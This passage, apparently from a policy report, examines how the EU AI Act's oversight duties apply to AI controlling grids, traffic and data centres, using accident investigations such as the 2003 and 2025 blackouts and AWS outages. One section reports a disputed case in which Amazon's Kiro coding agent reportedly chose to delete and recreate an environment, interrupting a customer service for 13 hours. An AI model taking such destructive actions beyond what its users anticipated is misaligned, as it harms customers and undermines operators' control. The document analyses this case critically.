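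It can be hard to judge a controller from its actions. In one case, the water in the main pipe was to be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C). The thermometer in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the pipe. An operator who knew the limit could easily have taken this for a mistake and lowered the setting. But if the main pipe's thermometer had been the faulty one, the AI would have learned to deliver water that was too warm, while the reading used to check the limit still showed 45°F. The operator's screen would have had to show both readings and the difference between them.

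The savings were also smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when a cooling failure would matter most. The machines were then running close to capacity, which left little to optimise.

Outside assessments are cautious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence consists of two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source. That seems slightly too strict, because Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, say their core reinforcement-learning method is similar to the one used in the data centres. For an operator, being able to stop the system matters more than whether it counts as reinforcement learning.

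Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings that companies report are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another data centre would achieve. It notes that people still cite Google's 2016 figure of up to 40 per cent as a benchmark.

It is unclear how Google's system works today. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), operators review the AI's recommendations and carry them out, with more automation to come. This contradicts Google's statement that the AI took direct control in 2018. The magazine may have described the older system. Google is the better source on what it did in 2018, but its post is eight years old and may not describe the system running in 2026.

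### Traffic lights in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, a long-running example in road traffic, adjusts traffic lights in Pittsburgh, USA. The US Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* credits Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon University with developing the system. Cameras, radar and other sensors measure the traffic at each junction. According to GCN (2022), a news site on government technology, Surtrac then plans how to move that traffic through and sends the plan to the signal controller and to neighbouring junctions. No operator approves the individual changes. Surtrac was first installed in 2012, and in 2022 the city planned to equip close to 150 junctions.

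Surtrac would probably be high-risk in Europe, because the Commission lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as an example of a high-risk system. It would also blur the Act's roles of provider and deployer. According to Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, the university has an agreement with the city to operate Surtrac on its signals. The people who know the system best therefore also oversee it, but the city's own staff may have less practice in overruling it.

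Mobility Lab reports that pedestrians complained early on of endless waits at lights that Surtrac had optimised for cars. The system was working, but its objective was badly chosen. A conflict monitor would not have detected this, since no conflicting directions were green at once, and figures on car delays would have looked good. The operators responded quickly with the help of local groups. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes a later upgrade that coordinated the signals with the walk lights, giving pedestrians much more time to cross, and added web-based monitoring of the system's performance.

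How a traffic operator overrides or stops Surtrac is much less well documented than how Surtrac plans signal timings. Because it works through existing signal controllers, a junction could presumably return to an ordinary timing plan. A city buying such a system would need to confirm this, and to know whether it can take one junction out of the system's control without disrupting the timing of neighbouring junctions.

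Surtrac calculates its plans from current traffic, so its performance does not show how well controllers that learn by trial and error would work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tested one such controller in a simulation of a single junction, where it cut average delays by 11 to 32 per cent depending on the direction of travel. The study also identifies several obstacles to using these controllers on the street, including too little testing under changing demand. Learned controllers have been used on real roads for tasks other than running traffic signals. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) concerns speed limits that adjust to traffic, and it cites a 2022 test in Nashville of 100 vehicles with learned controllers meant to smooth motorway traffic.

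### Heating inside buildings

The nearest examples for heating are also in buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that learning agents began controlling the heating, ventilation and cooling of a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe in 2020, after training in a detailed simulation of the building. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a learned controller ran the heat pumps and hot-water tanks of 20 houses.

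Both systems changed settings by themselves. It is unclear what the building's staff or residents could see, how they could stop the system, or whether they ever did, so the cases offer little evidence about oversight. Both systems are also smaller in scale than a heating network. If the controller in a single building fails, a caretaker can switch to a thermostat while the rooms slowly cool. A fault in a town's heating network could affect thousands of homes, and the operator would need a fallback for pumps and valves at many sites. Water and gas networks differ even more, because a wrong setting can contaminate drinking water or put a pipe under dangerous pressure.

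### Rare emergencies

Even a perfect record in normal use is weak evidence about rare events. If dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate, and a controller runs for T years without one, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T a year.

In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the AI ran two sites on alternate days for three months, or about a quarter of a year of operation in total. Even if it had no dangerous failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 0.25 = 12 a year. To show that such failures happen less than once in ten years, a company would need 30 years of operation without one. The company could instead observe 30 similar sites for a year, but they would run the same software, so a fault that appears only in an extreme heatwave could affect all of them in the same week or not appear that year.

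Watching operators has the same limitation. If an emergency occurs once a year at a random time, the chance that it begins during eight hours of observation is about 1 in 1,100. Koster was fortunate to see an unforecast overload, and an experienced operator could solve it with familiar methods.

Google got its good results within deliberately narrow limits and said it would widen them as the technology matured. Once the limits are wider, the earlier results will no longer cover everything the controller may do. TenneT's operators likewise got to know a fixed list of plans, and that experience is weak evidence of how they would judge an unfamiliar plan during a storm.

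The lack of reported overrides is also hard to interpret. Operators may rarely have needed to intervene, may have intervened often without anyone publishing it, or may have missed faults that did no visible harm. To tell these apart, a network company would have to record every exit from AI control, the reason, and the time since the first abnormal reading. It would also have to search the logs for faults that should have led to an exit but did not.

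## Accident investigations

Accident investigators reconstruct, sometimes to the second, what people in a control room knew and what they could still do. They provide some of the evidence that companies leave out when describing their own AI tools. Detailed records exist for three failures: the North American blackout of August 2003, the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025. All three involved conventional automation that followed rules engineers had written, so they show what people need to oversee automation, but not how learned controllers behave.

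The AI Act did not apply to any of these systems. This section's statements about what Article 13 or Article 14 would have changed are inferences, not investigators' findings, and are based on the assumption that the automation was high-risk AI.

### Silent alarms in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio on the grid of the power company FirstEnergy, whose operators had been working without alarms for almost two hours. The two governments set up a joint inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, whose *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the failure minute by minute.

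Nobody can watch every measurement on a large grid, so operators rely on alarms to notice changes. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event until the program's buffers overflowed. From then on it produced no on-screen, audible or printed alarms, and nothing warned the operators that it had stopped. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the fault to software compiled from four million lines of code.

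The rest of the control system still collected correct measurements and could operate switches remotely. Operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the displays by hand, though this would have been slow. FirstEnergy's operators did not know, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

At 14:41 the main server failed and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but most of the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this.

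The failing computers paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server, saw that all the expected programs were running and believed they had solved the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

| Time | Grid and computers | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nobody tells the computer staff |
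| 14:27 | A 345 kV line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | At 14:32 the neighbouring company AEP calls about it, and the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then the backup | Screens slow down |
| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and stays out | Nobody notices |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and stays out | Nobody notices |
| 15:36 | The remaining lines carry more power | The regional coordinator calls about a possible overload |
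| 15:41 | The first line disconnects for good | AEP calls again within minutes |
| 15:42 | The alarm program is still frozen | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarms |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects | The cascade begins |

The three lines that touched trees were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings when they failed for good. Only the third had exceeded its normal rating, after the 15:32 failure, so an alarm for excessive flow could have given advance warning only for that line. The simpler alarms that report a disconnected line were also missing, and they were more important.

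The neighbouring utility AEP, the regional coordinator, a nuclear power station and FirstEnergy's own field staff all telephoned the operators about possible line failures or overloads. When AEP reported the first problem, the operator saw no matching alarm on FirstEnergy's screen and concluded that the report was wrong or irrelevant, although AEP's data was correct.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. It received signals that circuit breakers had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They discovered the 15:05 failure only that evening.

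When the operator finally mentioned the alarms at 15:42, about 24 minutes remained before the Sammis-Star line failed. The only way to repair the alarm program was to restart the whole control system. The operators decided against this because the grid was already in a precarious state, the restart might take a long time, and they would have even fewer functions until it finished. This was reasonable given what they knew, but it left them with a broken alarm program that they could not safely stop.

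The operators could still have changed the output of power stations, rerouted power or disconnected customers, and had the authority to do all three. The usual procedure for relieving a line, which cuts scheduled power trades, takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. AEP asked for such a cut at 15:35, and the line it was meant to protect failed six minutes later.

According to EEPower, losing the Sammis-Star line closed the high-voltage route from eastern into northern Ohio and overloaded neighbouring lines. Less than five minutes later, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of the final separations happened within about ten seconds, too fast for any operator to do anything useful.

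If the alarm program had been high-risk AI, Article 14(4)(a), which requires that people overseeing a system be able to monitor it for anomalies, would have been the provision most likely to change the outcome. A separate device could have sent the program a test event every minute and sounded a bell if no alarm came back. The operators would have known about the failure by about 14:16, about 50 minutes before they lost the second line. The task force points out that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's was not. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who notices when an alarm has failed.

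Article 13 would probably have helped less. The alarm program had failed before, so a careful provider would have listed this as a limitation. But it had never failed in this way, and FirstEnergy's computer staff did not recognise the problem. A general instruction to check the program after a long period without alarms might have been enough, since the operators did not need to know why it had stalled.

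A warning about automation bias, under Article 14(4)(b), would also have been relevant. But there is little evidence that such warnings work, so a warning alone would probably not have made the operator believe AEP.

Even if the operators had known that their alarms had failed, the trees would still have been untrimmed and the coordinator's tools still broken. NERC, the North American reliability organisation, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blamed the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations involved. This finding is a caution against reading Article 14 as a list of screen features. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failures at once and could easily have telephoned the control room.

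### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a panel of 49 European experts found no single cause. The blackout was the first in Europe to be driven by excessive voltage.

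The operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had spent the previous half hour on a different problem. From 12:03, power and voltage across the grid oscillated about 0.6 times a second for almost five minutes. According to Red Eléctrica's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025), voltage on the 400 kV grid moved between 375 and 410 kV, depending on the substation.

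Following an agreed procedure, the operators connected more lines, cut exports to France and set the direct-current link with France to a constant flow. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, and they took similar measures and also cut exports to Portugal. They did not know what had started the first oscillation. Red Eléctrica later traced it to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspected a fault in the plant's internal controls, which it said the owner would have to explain.

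The measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lines that carry less power push voltage up. Red Eléctrica describes this as a known side effect that it had to accept because damping the oscillations took priority.

The operators had also disconnected some of the reactors that hold voltage down, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. The Spanish government's report lists eight reactors that they switched out between 12:04 and 12:24 and five that they switched in between 12:26 and 12:28, which left three fewer connected than at noon. Only three of those five were among the eight. The operators disconnected one reactor, at Morata near Madrid, at 12:24, two minutes after voltage had begun to rise, and reconnected it at 12:28.

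Red Eléctrica also looked for another gas-fired power station in the south, because such stations can adjust voltage continuously. The one it chose needed an hour and a half to connect, and the grid collapsed long before that.

The Spanish government and Red Eléctrica give different accounts of what the operators could see at 12:30. The government describes voltages of 410 to 420 kV that had passed a peak and were falling, while Red Eléctrica describes a continuing upward trend. They agree that every voltage on the transmission grid was still within Spain's limit of 435 kV.

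### Eighty seconds of rising voltage

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across the 400 kV grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in the province of Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
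| 12:33:20.6 | Frequency falls below 49 Hz and relays begin to disconnect customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:22.0 | Frequency falls below 48 Hz, the last step for disconnecting customers |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The voltage rise reinforced itself. Most of Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power, which lowers voltage, in a fixed proportion to the power they generated. When they generated less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. About 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced their output in the first minute. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and they stopped absorbing it when the transformer tripped. The higher voltage then disconnected more plants.

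Power Magazine reports from the panel's findings that conventional power stations should have counteracted the voltage rise, but several did less than required. Some plants had also set their protection to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. The operators could not see either weakness on their screens. They also could not see most of the small rooftop solar systems, some of which switched off automatically as voltage rose.

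Shunt reactors were the operators' most direct remedy for high voltage, and ENTSO-E estimates that about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. The first large disconnection came 57 seconds after the voltage started to climb. Ten minutes earlier, they had taken about four minutes to connect the first reactor after the first sign of rising voltage.

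An alarm set at the legal limit would not have helped much. In those 57 seconds, voltage at the Olmedilla substation rose from 413 to 428 kV, which was still below Spain's limit of 435 kV. The limit elsewhere in Europe was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, so a chain of disconnections could begin almost as soon as voltage passed the legal limit.

The automatic protection worked as designed but could not stop the collapse either. Relays completed all six steps of disconnecting customers in about a second and a half, but they respond to low frequency, and the original problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which probably made the voltage problem worse. The panel's simulations indicate that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, but that larger reserves of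 reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### Who was responsible for the voltage

Red Eléctrica (2026) responded to the final report by saying that it had not failed. It blamed the oscillations, improper disconnections of power plants, and generators that controlled voltage less well than the rules required. The panel found all of these problems, but it also lists the manually operated reactors and Spain's narrow safety margin among the causes. ENTSO-E states that the panel's report does not assign liability, so the report cannot settle whether Red Eléctrica was at fault.

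The operators' decision to change the setting of the direct-current link with France has received particular attention. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* presents simulations in which the grid collapses with either setting. That result is plausible for an event driven by voltage inside Spain, though the company was testing its own decision.

Earlier warnings are also in dispute. According to a parliamentary record of the Congreso de los Diputados, companies including the electricity firm Iberdrola had told Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages on the morning of the blackout and in the days before it. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes recordings in which technicians discuss irregularities as early as January. In Spain News' *Spain blackout audios raise fresh questions over what was known* reports Red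 Eléctrica's objection that people are misreading the recordings. Even if the warnings were as clear as the critics believe, they concerned unstable grid voltage. They would have justified keeping more reserves ready, but an operator at 12:31 could not have used them to predict the next two minutes.

### What the oversight duty could have changed in Spain

If a high-risk AI controller had operated Spain's reactors, the ability to override or stop it would have been useless in the final 80 seconds, because nobody could have compared the options in time. This is the clearest real example of the time condition failing.

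An AI controller alone would not have been enough. The voltage controller in the running example takes one action a minute, so it could have switched at most one or two reactors before the Granada transformer tripped. A simple automatic switch that connects a reactor when the voltage exceeds a set level could have acted much sooner. The panel therefore recommends automatic control of reactors, which does not require AI.

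The operators had a better opportunity between 12:22 and 12:32. The most relevant ability is again the one in Article 14(4)(a), here understanding the system's remaining capacity. A display could have shown that about 42 per cent of reactor capacity was idle, how far each voltage was from the level at which plants disconnect, and how quickly it could reach that level. The panel similarly recommends real-time visibility of reactive power reserves. With this information, the operators might have switched in more reactors after 12:28.

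A display would have improved the operators' decision, but the right choice would still not have been obvious. They might have decided against connecting extra reactors, because voltage had dropped sharply twice in the previous half hour and the reactors would have made a third drop worse.

Article 13 would have required the provider to describe foreseeable circumstances that reduce the controller's performance, including volatile voltage after an oscillation. But the provider could hardly have known that particular power stations would respond too weakly or disconnect too early. The companies that owned the stations had that information, or should have had it, and the duties do not require them to give it to a controller's provider.

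### How AWS's automation deleted an address

The third failure was in a cloud service, not a physical network. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service on which many other services depend, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The disruption lasted until 14:20 the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives specific details of what failed and when, but it is the company's own account, so it has not had the outside scrutiny that the two blackouts received.

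Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS entries for DynamoDB alone and updates them automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that one can fail without stopping the others.

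The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
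4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that had just come into force, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.
5. The deletion left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could update.

The clean-up and the delayed update were each harmless alone, like the two grid controllers that keep correcting each other across a border. Unlike in the grid case, AWS owned both sides and could examine all the records.

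### Diagnosis and the decision to switch automation off

AWS's engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the problem at 00:38, after 50 minutes. By 01:15 they had applied temporary fixes, which also repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. By 02:25 they had manually restored all the records. A stop button would not have helped at this stage, because the automation had already deleted the addresses and could make no further changes.

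The repair exposed a second problem. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them during the outage, and it now tried to restore so many at once that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies, and at 04:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which solved the problem by 05:28.

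A third failure followed, and this time switching off the automation fixed the problem. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic across servers, and automatic health checks to remove servers that do not respond. Because of the backlog, some new servers entered service before their network connections were ready. Their health checks alternately failed and passed, so the automation kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

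Customers began seeing connection errors at 05:30, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52. At 09:36 engineers disabled automatic failover. The healthy equipment came back into service and the connection errors ended. The engineers turned failover back on at 14:09, after the underlying services had recovered.

Stopping the failover was safe in this case because the removed equipment worked. If that equipment had been broken, the stop would have sent customers to it. The engineers therefore had to judge whether the health checks were right before they could safely overrule them, which may explain part of the two hours and 44 minutes between detection and the stop. An operator who sees a suspicious voltage reading must also judge whether it is right, but may have only two minutes to do so.

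After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove during a failover. This limit is set in advance, like the device that blocks the voltage controller after two tap steps without effect, and it works even if nobody has diagnosed the fault.

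AWS also describes a smaller failure during the outage. It had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account system if that system stopped responding. The system did respond, but with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Fallbacks often start when a component stops responding, so they can miss one that gives wrong answers, such as a stuck sensor.

If AWS's automation had been high-risk AI, Article 13 would probably not have prevented the first failure. It requires the provider to disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and AWS had not noticed the race condition. Article 15, on robustness, fits better because an Enactor that rechecked its plan immediately before each change would have been less likely to overwrite a newer plan.

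The ability to interpret output correctly, covered by Article 14(4)(c), might have shortened the third failure. A screen comparing the health checks with each server's actual traffic could have shown that the checks were wrong. Engineers already had the power to stop, covered by item (e), and it worked, but they needed time to find out that using it was the right thing to do. All of this is inference, and AWS's account does not describe what its engineers had on their screens.

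Similar automation in Europe might not be high-risk even if it used AI, because the test in the Commission's draft guidelines is whether a system directly protects physical integrity. The automation in this case affected the availability of a service. A network company whose control room depends on a cloud service could therefore be affected by such a failure without any right to information under Article 13.

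### Did an AI agent interrupt an Amazon service?

AI's role in another, much smaller interruption at AWS is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the cause was Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which can write software and change running systems by itself. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

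Amazon rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made this mistake but replies that an AI agent made it in this case.

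*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a forum page that reproduces newspaper text, gives more detail. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. They also said that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. The newspaper reported a second incident involving AI tools, which Amazon said did not affect any service that customers use.

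The two sides disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. An agent apparently chose a destructive action, and somebody had given it the access to carry it out. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption whatever tool the engineer had used. But an ordinary script deletes only what its author specified, and a colleague can read it beforehand. Someone who authorises an agent to fix a problem may not know that deletion is one of the options. Broad permissions are therefore riskier for an agent than for a script, so AI's involvement was not quite the coincidence Amazon suggests.

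An entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classes the event as an AI incident but adds little evidence. The summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view. It also describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, although the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed them. The anonymous employees and Amazon both have reasons to slant their accounts, so a published log of what the agent proposed and who approved it would be better evidence than either.

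Kiro would probably not be high-risk under the Act, since it is a general coding tool and a spending report has no safety function. The case is more relevant to a network company that gives a similar agent access to the computers behind its control room. If the Act covered that agent, the ability to disregard its output under Article 14(4)(d) would matter most, but only if the operator could use it before the deletion, since a stop button would come too late. Instructions under Article 13 could list which actions the agent takes without asking and which settings turn off its requests for approval.

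That is also an inference, and it depends on how strictly authorities read Article 14. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a provider could argue that an agent that deletes first and reports afterwards complies, as long as someone can monitor and stop it. The network company would then have to require approval itself, through the permissions it grants the agent.

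## Attempts to apply and test the duties

The AI Act requires providers of AI for critical infrastructure to check for themselves, in advance, whether operators can understand and stop a system, which accident investigators learn only after it has done harm.

### Self-assessment before use

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the wording from before the July 2026 amendments, providers of infrastructure AI must assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control. No notified body (an outside assessor that a member state has approved) takes part. The provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if there is no harmonised standard or substitute specification. The provider of a grid controller assesses its own system whether or not one exists, although there is still no agreed technical definition of effective oversight.

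According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a compliance guide, the provider must verify that it has a quality management system and complete technical documentation, and that the product's design, development and monitoring plan match that documentation. It must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. But the provider could record that the voltage controller has an off switch, confirm that the switch works and sign the declaration without ever watching an operator use it.

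There is a practical case for self-assessment, because few outside assessors know both machine learning and grid operation, and a provider that works closely with control rooms may understand the risks better than an outsider would. The weakness is that the provider wants to sell the product. A network company that builds its own controller would itself suffer from a blackout, but its engineers would still be assessing their own work.

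A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider had already planned do not count as substantial. If that exception covers the voltage controller's retraining every March, operators in 2031 could be supervising a controller noticeably different from the one last assessed in 2027.

The Commission can later extend third-party assessment to AI in critical infrastructure. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It would need evidence from systems in use, which the reporting rules may not produce.

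### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to give providers more precise specifications to meet. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service, which counted one published harmonised standard in October 2026.

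That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act and says it is not specific to any sector. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. A provider that follows EN 18286 should have orderly procedures for developing and checking its product, but it gains no presumption that an operator can understand or stop that product.

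The standard that matters most to operators is still a draft, and its structure has changed. In February 2026, VDE expected a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three:

- Logging (prEN 18229-1) went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records.
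- Transparency (prEN 18229-2) contains terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.
- Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) came out in Germany on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October.

The contents list of the oversight draft, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is promising for control rooms. One clause covers the "reaction timeframe", which matters for the overloaded line that leaves an operator 15 minutes. Another covers cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time, such as the falling frequency that leaves 1.6 seconds. The draft groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review afterwards. It also has a clause on limits to residual risk where the provider relies on measures that the deployer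 carries out. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and reaching a safe state.

The draft covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. That clause is less than a page long, compared with about two pages for the rules on remote biometric identification, so it has little room to set out a full experiment.

None of the European drafts on Portail Qualité's list is specific to electricity, gas, water or heating. The closest is a planned report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure. A provider will therefore have to work out the reaction timeframe for its own kind of network, and two providers of similar controllers could choose different timeframes.

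The comment period on the oversight draft ended less than 14 months before the duties begin. The drafters still have to address the comments, and a finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Official Journal has cited it. Citation took almost three months for EN 18286. BSI announced the standard's publication on 24 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October. Anyone designing a controller for sale in December 2027 will have to do much of the work from a draft. AESIA wrote its oversight guideline to fill this gap, but the guideline refers to the old combined standard and will need updating.

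### A cable monitor and a set of checklists

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, tested the Act on one of its own products, Smart Cable Guard, which monitors medium-voltage power cables. The system locates weak spots by detecting partial discharges, small electrical sparks in damaged insulation, and reports faults after they occur. Agrell's *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application* describes how eight experts in energy, AI, law and assurance assessed the product.

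The group first had to decide which parts were AI. The machine-learning models clearly were, but some simple statistical rules needed a closer look. The group identified two AI elements and found that a single function can contain more than one AI element.

Classifying Smart Cable Guard was harder. The experts considered whether using its data directly put people or property at risk, and noted that for predictive maintenance, the answer depends on how a company uses the tool. They concluded that the product is not high-risk because it only advises. DNV placed it in the "transparency risk" category, which is a little surprising because that category's duties mostly concern things like chatbots and AI-generated content. Agrell does not explain which of those duties would apply to a cable monitor.

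This assessment dates from 2025, before the amended definition and the Commission's draft guidelines. The guidelines exclude a similar maintenance tool for gas pipelines, which supports the assessment's result. However, their general part does not treat human involvement as a reason for leaving a system out of Annex III, which undermines the assessment's reasoning.

The eight specialists decided that the product was not high-risk, so they did not need to examine whether operators could oversee it. Their effort went into deciding whether Articles 13 and 14 applied. DNV chose a large group partly for training, and a normal assessment would need fewer people, but Agrell still warns that the decision was less clear than the group had expected.

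*Evaluation of the impact of the AI act on transmission system operators* (Pisz-Weglarz, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Wien, reviews the whole Act from the perspective of electricity transmission companies. It provides three checklists, covering the requirements for high-risk systems, the provider's obligations and the deployer's obligations.

Three points remained unclear:

- which of a grid company's activities count as managing and operating critical infrastructure
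- what a safety component is
- how a company can assess its own AI risks without official guidance

To deal with the first two, the thesis rates each activity as high, medium or low risk, then separately assesses how critical the AI system is to safety within that activity. This scheme would not automatically treat a weak forecasting tool in a vital process the same as a powerful controller in a minor one.

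Pisz-Weglarz then compared the Act with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and wrote extra controls for the legal requirements the standard did not cover. The resulting process assigns each step to grid specialists or IT specialists. A case study describes what Austrian Power Grid, Austria's main transmission company, already has in place.

The division of labour has practical value, since a written rule about who must inform whom might have helped during the 2003 blackout in Ohio. But a company can complete every item on a list of assigned duties and still not know whether its night shift would recognise a stuck sensor.

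### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues place ways of checking oversight on a scale from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been adequately trained and told about automation bias. An auditor can check these items in an afternoon. The list could grow without limit, for example with items on the overseer's skills or on how long a person may monitor without a break.

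Researchers could test human oversight by having people oversee the system for a set time and recording whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correct bad outputs properly. They could also compare two designs of the same screen. Such tests provide evidence of whether oversight works, but they need specialists in human behaviour, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, and whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new test.

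Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are not clear enough. This is sensible for low-risk systems but seems risky for a grid controller, because a checklist can clearly show that oversight measures are in place without showing whether they work. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had alarms, authority and telephones, and would have passed many of the items.

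*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to match the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them. It sorts the obligations into eleven groups and labels each verification method as a control, which checks procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

All seven methods listed for human oversight are controls. One is to confirm that an operator can take over at any time, and another is to assess whether people can supervise the system and intervene. Three others, on informed consent, user preferences and opting out, make little sense in a control room. By contrast, five of the seven methods for robustness are tests, including stress testing and deliberate fault injection.

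This split leaves out the case that matters most here, which is how an operator responds when a sensor sticks. Engineers who inject a stuck sensor learn only what the controller does, and auditors who inspect the off switch learn only that it exists. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as complete, and an assessor could combine the two checks, but a provider that used the mapping as it stands could finish its oversight checks without measuring any human response.

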